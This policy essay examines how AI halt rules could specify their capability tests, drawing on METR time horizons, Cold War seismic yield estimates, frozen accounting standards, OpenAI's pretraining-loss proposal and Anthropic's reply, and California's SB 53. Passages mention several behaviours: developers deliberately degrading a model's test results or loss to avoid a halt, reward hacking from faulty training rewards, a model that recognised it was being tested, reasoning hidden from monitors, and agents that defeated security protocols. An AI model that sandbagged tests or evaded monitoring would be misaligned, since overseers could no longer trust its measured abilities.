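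METR also tried other defensible curves. For Opus 4.6, the highest resulting estimate was about one and a half times the lowest. Correcting for errors in the task lengths might reduce the model's time horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Most of the adjustments lowered recent models' estimated 50% time horizons, and most results stayed within the existing confidence intervals. METR still considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty. Even so, an official could favor a particular model just by choosing the curve.

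The required success rate matters even more than the choice of curve. METR also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. For Opus 4.6 it is a little over one hour, compared with about 12 hours at 50%. If a clause sets the limit at "a time horizon of 10 hours" without giving the success rate, Opus 4.6 could be either over the limit or far below it.

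#### The scaffold

If a better scaffold adds s units to every model's ability, the chance of success becomes σ(θ + s − b), and the effective threshold falls by s. In the worked example, the publisher's new tasks raised the threshold by 0.6. A scaffold worth 0.6 units would cancel that increase, so the rule would again stop the model with θ = 2.0.

In the same January revision, METR changed its scaffold from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. To isolate the effect, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both scaffolds. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect, so a halt threshold of 150 minutes would have stopped it only with Inspect. The estimate for o3 fell from 94 minutes with Vivaria to 78 with Inspect.

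These differences may exaggerate the scaffold's influence. A task-by-task comparison found a statistically significant difference for only two models, o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with Vivaria. The gap for Sonnet 4.5 may be due to chance. On the new suite, o3's estimates were almost the same, at 116 and 119 minutes. METR concludes that the scaffold explains a relatively small share of the January changes.

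Other scaffolds have affected scores much more. GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, differed by 30 points between setups. METR was comparing two general-purpose frameworks and had no reason to tailor either to one developer's models.

Statisticians can try to estimate s separately from θ. *CurveShift* (2026), a paper on measuring the progress of AI agents, describes other research that used item response theory to separate the model's contribution to coding benchmark performance from the scaffold's. That research covers a single point in time, so it can't show how the two contributions change as models and scaffolds improve.

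#### The number of attempts

A rule must also specify how many attempts a model gets. If a model may try each task twice and needs to succeed only once, its chance of passing a task rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)², assuming the attempts are independent. On the old suite in the worked example, this would lower the effective threshold from 1.83 to about 0.77, a larger shift than replacing 30 tasks caused.

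A model's repeated attempts at a task are not independent. If they were, METR's standard curves imply that they would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. A model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, so a second attempt helps less than it would if attempts were independent. The benefit depends on the model and the task, so a legislature could not work it out from the number of attempts alone.

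### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Changes in measurement caused a long Cold War dispute over an arms-control treaty. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. The limit applied from March 31, 1976. Neither country had ratified the treaty by the mid-1980s, but both said they would observe the limit.

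American officials had no direct access to Soviet tests. They recorded the seismic waves from each explosion, calculated its magnitude and converted the magnitude into kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for Congress, gives the general form of the equation:

Magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The government kept its values for A and B secret. It had derived the relationship from American and French explosions, mainly in Nevada, where hot and partly molten rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lies on cold, solid rock that carries the waves well, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal than an equally powerful one in Nevada. The bias correction allows for this difference. If the correction is too small, every Soviet test looks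 larger than it was.

Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published an equation for large explosions in Nevada. With a bias correction k for the Soviet sites, it becomes:

log₁₀(yield) = 1.25 × (magnitude − k) − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. The same signal gives very different yields depending on k:

| Bias correction k | Estimated yield at magnitude 6.2 | Magnitude that counts as 150 kilotons |
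|---|---|---|
| 0 | 630 kilotons | 5.70 |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons | 5.90 |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | 6.05 |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | 6.15 |

According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government chose a correction of 0.2 in 1977, although the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40 for the Kazakh site. They favored 0.45. Even with that correction, the estimated yields of the largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, which they expected further seismological work to explain.

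Under their equation, a correction of 0.2 lowers every estimate by 44%. That fits what critics said at the time. The columnist Jack Anderson's *U.S. Can't Tell If Russia Cheats on Test Ban* (1982) dated the change to 1978 and said American scientists had secretly doubled the size of the permitted explosions. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* says the Soviets nearly doubled the yields of their tests within a year of the change. Anderson reported that intelligence experts suspected a leak.

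If the critics were right, the Soviet Union had learned of the new effective limit and tested up to it. AI developers could do the same if a revision raised an effective threshold. But the Office of Technology Assessment describes more innocent explanations for the larger tests. The Soviets may have moved their high-yield testing from another site to Kazakhstan, and a similar pattern had appeared in Kazakhstan in the two years before the treaty.

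#### The CIA's change in 1986

The CIA changed the method again in January 1986. Gordon's New York Times article *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* (1986) reported that the new procedures lowered estimates of Soviet yields by about 20%. Expert panels working for the Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency had recommended a change. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, opposed it, arguing that seismic readings were not a sound basis for judging Soviet tests.

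The treaty limit stayed at 150 kilotons, but the CIA now estimated 150 kilotons for a test it would previously have estimated at about 188. A Soviet explosion could therefore produce a stronger signal before it appeared to break the limit.

The revision mattered because President Reagan's administration had already found, in December 1985, that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Gordon reported that some tests still appeared to exceed the limit under the new method, but that seismologists generally thought the excess was within the margin of error.

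The official finding did not change. Reagan (1987) told Congress in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* that the government was reviewing its methods for estimating yields and that, for now, "that finding stands." The report also noted that the two countries had agreed to excuse one or two slight, unintended breaches a year because the measurements were uncertain.

*Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) describes the disagreement behind that statement. In 1987 an interagency committee split three to three. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense believed that the Soviets had probably violated the treaty, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. The deciding issue was the bias correction, and Reagan broke the tie in favor of the charge. Hafemeister was the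 State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing that year and believes politics influenced the process, so his account is that of a participant on one side.

The Office of Technology Assessment supported that side on the technical question. It reported in 1988 that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method used to estimate yield. About as many American tests were over the limit when estimated by the same method. All the Soviet estimates were within the range expected if the true yields were 150 kilotons or less.

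Some of the apparent breaches came from random error. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half of its explosions will measure slightly above the limit. Combining several independent measurements reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct a bias, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. Similarly, running an AI model more times gives a more precise average, but it can't show whether the test suite is harder than the one the legislature had in mind.

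The president decided whether the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and could weigh the estimates as he chose, so the CIA's 20% revision did not settle the question. Under an automatic rule that imposed a penalty whenever the official estimate exceeded 150 kilotons, the CIA's new method would have removed the penalty for any test with an old estimate between 150 and about 188 kilotons. The officials who chose the bias correction would then have had much of the power that Reagan exercised in 1987.

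In 1988 American scientists helped resolve the dispute by measuring the yield directly at the Soviet site, using a system called CORRTEX. They placed a cable in a hole near the bomb and estimated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Hafemeister reports that the US government withdrew the charge in 1990, after these measurements and a proper allowance for the geology. Because a kiloton is a unit of energy, scientists could check the seismic formula against a different kind of instrument. METR has no comparable instrument for ability. If two editions of its suite give different results for a model, METR can run more tasks, but it must again decide which tasks to use.

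## Rules that fix one version of the test

A legislature that can't check a new edition of the test against an independent measure of ability may decide to allow no new editions. US regulators and commercial lenders have long written rules this way for technical standards and accounting methods.

### What a rule has to specify

US agencies often require companies to follow technical standards written by private bodies, such as fire codes. An agency can incorporate a standard by reference, which means referring to it instead of copying it out. Under section 51.1(f) in title 1 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the reference covers only the edition that the Director of the Federal Register has approved: "Future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included."

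An agency that wants to use a later edition has to adopt it openly. Counsel Stack's *How does an agency change or remove an approved incorporation?* (2022) reproduces the procedure, which starts with a published notice of the change. But early editions of the Code contained many references to superseded publications while agencies enforced the newer ones, so a company that obeyed the regulation as printed could have followed the wrong standard.

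The agency must also give the publication's title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number, according to eCFR, the government's online version of the Code. Those details are enough to find a printed standard but not to fix one version of an AI test, because the score also depends on the software and resources the model is given. A halt rule would need a stored copy of the tasks, answers and scoring code, and would have to specify the scaffold, the number of attempts and a limit on time, money or computing power.

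Federal agencies have to show that people can readily examine and obtain the printed standards their rules incorporate. But if anyone can obtain a halt rule's tasks, developers may train on them, deliberately or not. One way around this is to leave the tasks with a custodian and publish a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the files. After a test, a developer could use the hash to confirm that the custodian had used the original tasks, although the developer would still have accepted the rule without seeing them.

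OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* describes a contest with nearly all of these details fixed. More than 1,000 participants tried to predict held-out text (kept out of training) from a fixed dataset as accurately as possible. Each entry's model and training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most 10 minutes on eight H100 chips. OpenAI supplied the scoring scripts, which made more than 2,000 submissions easy to compare.

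A contest ends after a few months, but a halt rule may have to work for years. Over that time, the ability needed to pass the test can change even if drafters fix every condition. A budget of $200 per attempt buys more computing power as prices fall, which makes the test easier to pass. A scaffold from 2026 may suit a 2028 model badly and lower its score, which makes the test harder to pass. If an AI model grades the answers, nobody can run the test as written once that model's owner withdraws it.

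### Loan contracts and "frozen GAAP"

Business loans often limit the borrower's debt to a multiple of its yearly earnings, say 3.5. If the borrower exceeds the limit, the lender may demand early repayment. In the United States, the debt and earnings figures usually come from accounts that follow generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which the Financial Accounting Standards Board revises. Under a "frozen GAAP" clause, the borrower calculates the ratio by the accounting rules in force when the parties signed.

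The board's 2016 standard on leases, which brought most long-term leases onto company balance sheets, shows why lenders and borrowers want such clauses. Suppose a company has $320 million of debt and earns $100 million a year, a ratio of 3.2. If its loan contract counts everything owed on the balance sheet as debt, and the new standard adds $60 million of leases, the ratio rises to 3.8 and the company breaks the limit without borrowing more. Under a frozen clause, the ratio stays at 3.2.

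Many contracts let either side ask to renegotiate the limit after an accounting change, and the old rules apply until both sides agree. Neither side can then change the limit alone, and neither can the accounting board. A federal agency, by contrast, can adopt a new edition without the consent of the companies it regulates. The frozen clause makes extra work for the borrower, which has to keep calculating by rules it no longer uses for anything else.

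A lender can also waive a breach it considers harmless. Under an automatic halt rule, nobody can waive a breach, so any fault in the fixed version of the test has its full effect.

### Two directions of failure

A fixed test can be too easy for the danger it stands for, and then it triggers the halt too early. Suppose a legislature fears attacks on well-defended networks but requires a halt once a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's undefended cyber range. That rule would have stopped Mythos Preview in April 2026, whether or not the model could attack a defended network.

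While every model is far below the threshold, a developer has little reason to pay for a better test. Once its model is about to cross it, the developer has a strong financial motive to demand a revision and, quite possibly, a sound technical argument for one. Officials then have to judge that argument when industry pressure is greatest.

The opposite failure occurs when the test misses the dangerous ability and so doesn't trigger a halt. Companies won't complain that they weren't halted, so the fault may remain until another test finds the ability or somebody uses it to cause harm.

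The training-compute threshold for frontier models is a current example, though it is a quantity and not a test. California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act set it at 10^26 operations, but better training methods have made that limit less relevant. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations to train, including models that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports the disclosure and adds that Anthropic has urged a lower threshold of 10^25 since June.

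| | Test too easy for the danger | Test misses the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the halt trigger | Fires too early | Stays silent |
| Who notices | The halted developer, immediately | Possibly nobody until harm occurs |
| Pressure to revise | Strongest just when the rule would apply | Weak |
| Example | A halt at completion of The Last Ones | A limit of 10^26 operations |

### OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss

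Drafters who want a fixed test to last could choose a measure that models won't max out soon. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss as such a measure. He wants developers to compare their models by it and to base shared safety standards on it.

A language model predicts text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Its loss on a text of N tokens is:

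L = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

Here p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the actual first token, and so on. Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity, e^L, expresses the same information. Unlike the 70% clause, a limit on loss applies when the loss falls to it.

Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the model gave the correct token a geometric average probability of about 37%. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, which is a probability of about 47% under the same assumption. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November has a loss of 0.732.

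The measure is attractive for a halt rule because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, and because a developer can calculate it before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It might also give warning of abilities that no existing test covers.

Loss also has no near floor. In theory it is the sum of two parts, L = H + D, where H is the unpredictability of the text itself and D is the model's avoidable error. Training can reduce D toward zero but can't reduce H. Nobody knows H for OpenAI's code, and Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the proposal's difficulties. If drafters set a limit below H, no model could reach it.

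Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements," and would not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a "concrete milestone" (quoted in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). The proposal therefore includes a condition for restarting, which many halt clauses lack. But OpenAI has published neither the first limit nor the evidence that would satisfy the monitoring condition, as *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out. Even if everyone agreed on the perplexity limit, somebody would have to judge when the halt could end.

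The date when models would reach a fixed limit on loss is also unpredictable. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit 0.03 below the best current model's loss would have been about 16 months away at the old rate, but is little more than two months away at the new one.

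### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit, the most important being that it ignores everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. The capability scores in his comparison come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

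| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A fixed limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

Large gains in ability did come with lower loss in 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237 and a score of 179.4, and the company's strongest internal model, from November, has a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. But the gain in score for a given drop in loss varies a great deal. The internal model scored 6.9 points higher than Fable 5.2 with a loss 0.012 lower, while Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5 with a loss only 0.002 lower. 机器之心 also cites METR's finding that the capability index did not speed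 up nearly as much as OpenAI's loss did this year.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their loss stays the same. Ivanov used loss and release date to predict the Epoch index scores of 19 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. It might achieve less, because it would give companies a reason to move money and researchers into reinforcement learning.

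#### Different code and different units

Each company measures loss on its own code, so a loss of 0.25 at Anthropic can't be compared with a loss of 0.75 at OpenAI. Claude 1, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale. If a law set a limit of 0.75, Claude 1 would have crossed it three years ago and GPT-6.2 Astra still wouldn't have. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

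One answer is a shared dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make fairly easily. Ivanov's results offer some support, since they barely changed when he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other material. Leaked text would also be less of a worry than usual. A model trained on the shared dataset would have a lower loss and reach the limit sooner, so its developer would want to keep the text out.

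The drafters would also have to fix the unit over which loss is averaged. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose a passage has 300 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.90, for a total of 270. If a new tokenizer divides the passage into 270 longer tokens and the total stays the same, the average rises to 1.00. The model appears weaker even though it predicts the passage as well as before. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would avoid this.

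#### Making the number worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise a model's loss without weakening the finished product. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, for example, or train the model partly for some goal other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so a worse figure costs the company almost nothing. A company could lower its score on a broad capability index only by selling a worse product or misreporting the result, and auditors are more likely to catch that.

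In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so one Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot this trick easily, but they might struggle if a company changed its tokenizer or training objective and had plausible technical reasons. To catch subtler tricks, Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

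#### More reinforcement learning

The third objection concerns safety. Kaplan expects that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning to them. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one environment can teach a model to pursue high scores in unwanted ways.

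As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through the later stages of training together. In automated audits, where a lower score means less misaligned behavior, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better. This is thin support for a general rule, because there are only four models, all from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

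Stronger pretraining can also make models harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects AI monitors to improve as well, and he considers unrestricted reinforcement learning the greater danger.

#### Kaplan's alternative

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models. Developers would also wait for a period before using a new frontier model to build its successors, as Amodei has proposed.

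This combination would have caught o3 and would be harder for a company to manipulate. It would also be much harder to write into a rule as a fixed test, because the makers of a capability index add and drop benchmarks, tests of evasion have to be updated for new monitors, and Kaplan doesn't give a formula for combining the results. His plan therefore leaves more to the judgment of evaluators and companies than a single limit on loss would.

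### Arguments for and against a fixed version

The best argument for fixing the test is that whoever agrees to the rule, whether a developer signing an agreement or a legislature voting for a statute, knows which result will bring a halt. This matters most between competitors, because a company will hesitate to accept a limit if a rival could later influence the test. A developer can also run a fixed test during training and prepare for a halt. Nobody can loosen the rule by presenting a change as routine maintenance, because every change requires an open amendment.

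Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would know how to calculate loss, but they can't yet know how strict the limit will be or what they must show to resume.

A fixed version becomes less reliable over time as developers get to know it. Companies usually train toward a test to raise their scores, and if they do so here, the halt is triggered early. A company that fears a halt has the opposite incentive. It could learn which skills the fixed tasks require and train its model to do badly at only those, leaving intact the abilities that worry the legislature. Kaplan's point about cost suggests a partial remedy, choosing tests on which a company loses customers if its models do badly.

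Fixing the test also preserves its mistakes. A statute based on METR's 2025 method would have locked in the penalty that METR removed in March 2026. OpenAI's loss data may contain similar errors. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts that Ord is right. A legislature that fixed the dataset now would commit to it before the question was settled.

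### Who decides under a fixed version

At first the drafters decide when a halt happens, because they choose the tasks, the conditions and the score. Their control weakens as developers learn how different kinds of training affect the result. A developer that can raise or lower its result without changing the abilities the drafters cared about can largely choose whether to halt.

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would start with much of that control, since each would measure its own models on its own code. Outside evaluators could reduce it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to admit evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. Such evaluators could confirm that a company had used the same dataset and tokenizer each time, but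 a purely fixed rule doesn't make anyone responsible for judging whether loss is still a good enough measure of danger.

Sooner or later somebody will have to declare the test obsolete, and whoever may do that has the final say. In US regulation, the agency decides and must announce the change. In a frozen GAAP contract, the lender and borrower have to agree. Pachocki's essay does not name an adjudicator. Larsen and colleagues favor the proposal on balance, but make their support conditional on a reasonable third party.

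The choice of that party matters more the longer a limit lasts. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a halt, even if they couldn't yet use them in a large model. If the adjudicator then retired the test or relaxed the limit, the companies could apply all of those discoveries at once and quickly undo much of the delay.

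## Revision on a schedule

A legislature that fixes one edition of a test must still decide when to review it. It can write review dates into the rule, but what happens on those dates varies. Some laws only require an official to recommend changes. Some test publishers replace their questions on a schedule. A few rules use a formula that adjusts the threshold automatically.

### California's yearly review

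California's Senate Bill 53 requires only recommendations on updates. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise whether and how to update three definitions, which the law firm Morrison Foerster lists as frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. These definitions determine who must obey the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

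The department reports to the legislature, which is free to ignore its reports. A July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, but the enacted law leaves every change to legislators. The department still writes the first draft, and the statute tells it to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Those criteria favor a compute figure over a test score, because developers can't know a finished model's score before they train it.

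Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains the review as a guard against scope creep. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross a fixed compute threshold, including some the legislature never meant to cover. But by late 2026 the same threshold also did not cover most new Claude models, so the department will have to check whether it covers too little as well as too much.

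Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as an evidence dilemma in *Trust but Verify*. Policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they respond too early, or leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. The authors see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. Yearly recommendations suit that purpose, since a bad one does no harm unless the legislature adopts it. Such recommendations would suit a halt trigger less well, because an outdated test would stay in force until the legislature acted.

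#### The recommendations of November 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom acted before the first scheduled review. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to create bioweapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. The Government Operations Agency then prepared wider recommendations with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Newsom released them on November 18, six weeks before the Department of Technology's first report was due.

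The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes changes that go beyond definitions. The state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and prepare verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

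These powers would let officials halt a model without waiting for a review date or a test result, but they would not create an automatic trigger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that "emergency" is a standard of judgment and that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet it. If the state put a test score in the baseline standards, it would also have to choose the edition of the test, a choice that SB 53 now leaves to each developer.

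None of this is law yet. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of AI, wanted Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers instead. Even on Becerra's timetable, work on a bill will start about four months after the executive order.

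### How far models move between reviews

If time horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. A doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to tenfold growth a year. The two slower rates below are METR's January estimates for models released since 2023, one from its new task suite and one from its old.

| Time since last review | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 165 days |
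|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 6.9 times | 4.6 times |

A halt threshold shouldn't rise just because models have improved. The growth matters because the test must still be able to measure models up to the threshold and somewhat beyond it. To last a year at the fastest of these rates, a suite needs tasks ten times as long as the best model's current time horizon. METR's longest tasks in February took 30 hours, two and a half times the estimated time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. At the same rate, that margin would last less than five months.

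The delay after a review adds to the problem. If reviews are R months apart and each new threshold takes L months to come into force, the rule rests on evidence R + L months old just before the next revision takes effect. In California, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so a yearly review followed by ordinary legislation can leave a rule based on evidence two years old. Time horizons would have grown about a hundredfold over those two years.

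Quarterly reviews with the same legislative delay would reduce the growth to 18-fold. Yearly reviews with a one-month delay would reduce it to 12-fold, and quarterly reviews with a one-month delay to about twofold. A legislature that wants an up-to-date test therefore gains at least as much from letting someone adopt revisions quickly as from ordering more reviews. The European Commission, for example, can amend the AI Act's compute threshold at any time.

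#### What constant doubling leaves out

Models improve in jumps. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, and its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. Steady doubling every 3.6 months would have produced about eight. By March, Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast much too conservative. A review held just before Opus 4.6 came out could have found nothing urgent.

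The doubling time can change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8, growth between yearly reviews would be about a hundredfold.

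Errors in the time horizons also shift the date on which a model appears to cross a limit. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, a 10% error either way would mean that time horizons grow between about 8-fold and 13-fold a year. The time horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or more than four months of progress at that doubling time. The doubling time is therefore good enough for deciding how often to hold reviews, but it can't reliably show whether a particular model will cross the limit before the next review.

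Benchmark tasks also may not resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of time horizons at an 80% success rate with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived them from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But if the danger depends on AI doing long, messy projects, the calendar above could be much too fast.

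### Tests that replace their questions on a timetable

LiveBench, a general test of language models that academic and industry researchers launched in June 2024, shows what mandatory revision involves. Its developers draw questions from recent material such as mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and grade responses against correct answers instead of having another model judge them. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would be replaced in six months.

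Releases fell behind schedule, coming in June, July, August and November 2024 and then in April 2025. A research group can miss a date without much consequence, but if a halt rule required a new edition by a certain day, its drafters would have to decide whether the old edition stayed in force when the new one did not appear by then.

LiveBench labels each release with its date and ranks models within it. The maintainers run models on the new questions so that people can compare the models directly, but they don't convert a score on one release into an equivalent score on another (linking). A reader can therefore learn that one model beat another on the April questions, but not whether 70% in April took more ability than 70% in November.

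LiveCodeBench, a similar project for programming, records when each problem was first published, so testers can use only problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. Its developers found that some models from DeepSeek did much worse on problems published from September 2023 onward, which suggested that the models had seen the older ones in training. A regulator could also select problems by date to avoid contamination, but models with different training cutoffs would then face different problems, and someone would have to show that each set was equally hard.

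Rerunning older models provides some basis for comparison, if they are still available. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models that had old ones. Some of the others were no longer public, and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold. A law that relied on a regularly refreshed test could require developers to keep a few old models available for comparison.

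#### When a refresh turns a limit into a race

LiveBench's developers add harder tasks over time so that the test can still tell strong models apart. Suppose the publisher of a halt trigger's test does the same, always choosing new questions that the best current model solves half the time. Under the score formula used earlier, if all the questions are equally difficult, a model needs 0.85 units more ability than the best current model to score 70%.

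After each complete refresh, the 0.85-unit gap is measured again from the best model at that time. A company could improve its models indefinitely without a halt, as long as none gained 0.85 units before the next refresh. The rule would limit how fast models improve between editions instead of how capable they become. Some legislators might prefer that kind of limit, but the test's publisher would have chosen it for them while only trying to keep the test useful.

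### Thresholds that follow a formula

Rule-makers can also write a changing test into the rule itself. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies would have needed a license to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the exemption would have widened as open-weight models improved.

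If officials had measured power by training compute, the effective limit would have been:

T = max(10^26, C)

Here C is the compute used to train the largest open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest at the time, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, so the limit would have stayed at 10^26 at first. Once somebody released an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the limit would have tripled without any official having to approve the change.

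The reasoning works for export controls, because there is little point in restricting a model when foreign buyers can download a better one for free. It works badly for a halt trigger, because publishing one dangerous model would allow every other company to build models just as dangerous. Any developer willing to publish its weights could also raise its competitors' limit, including a developer in a country that the rule was meant to restrain. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it, so the formula never changed the limit.

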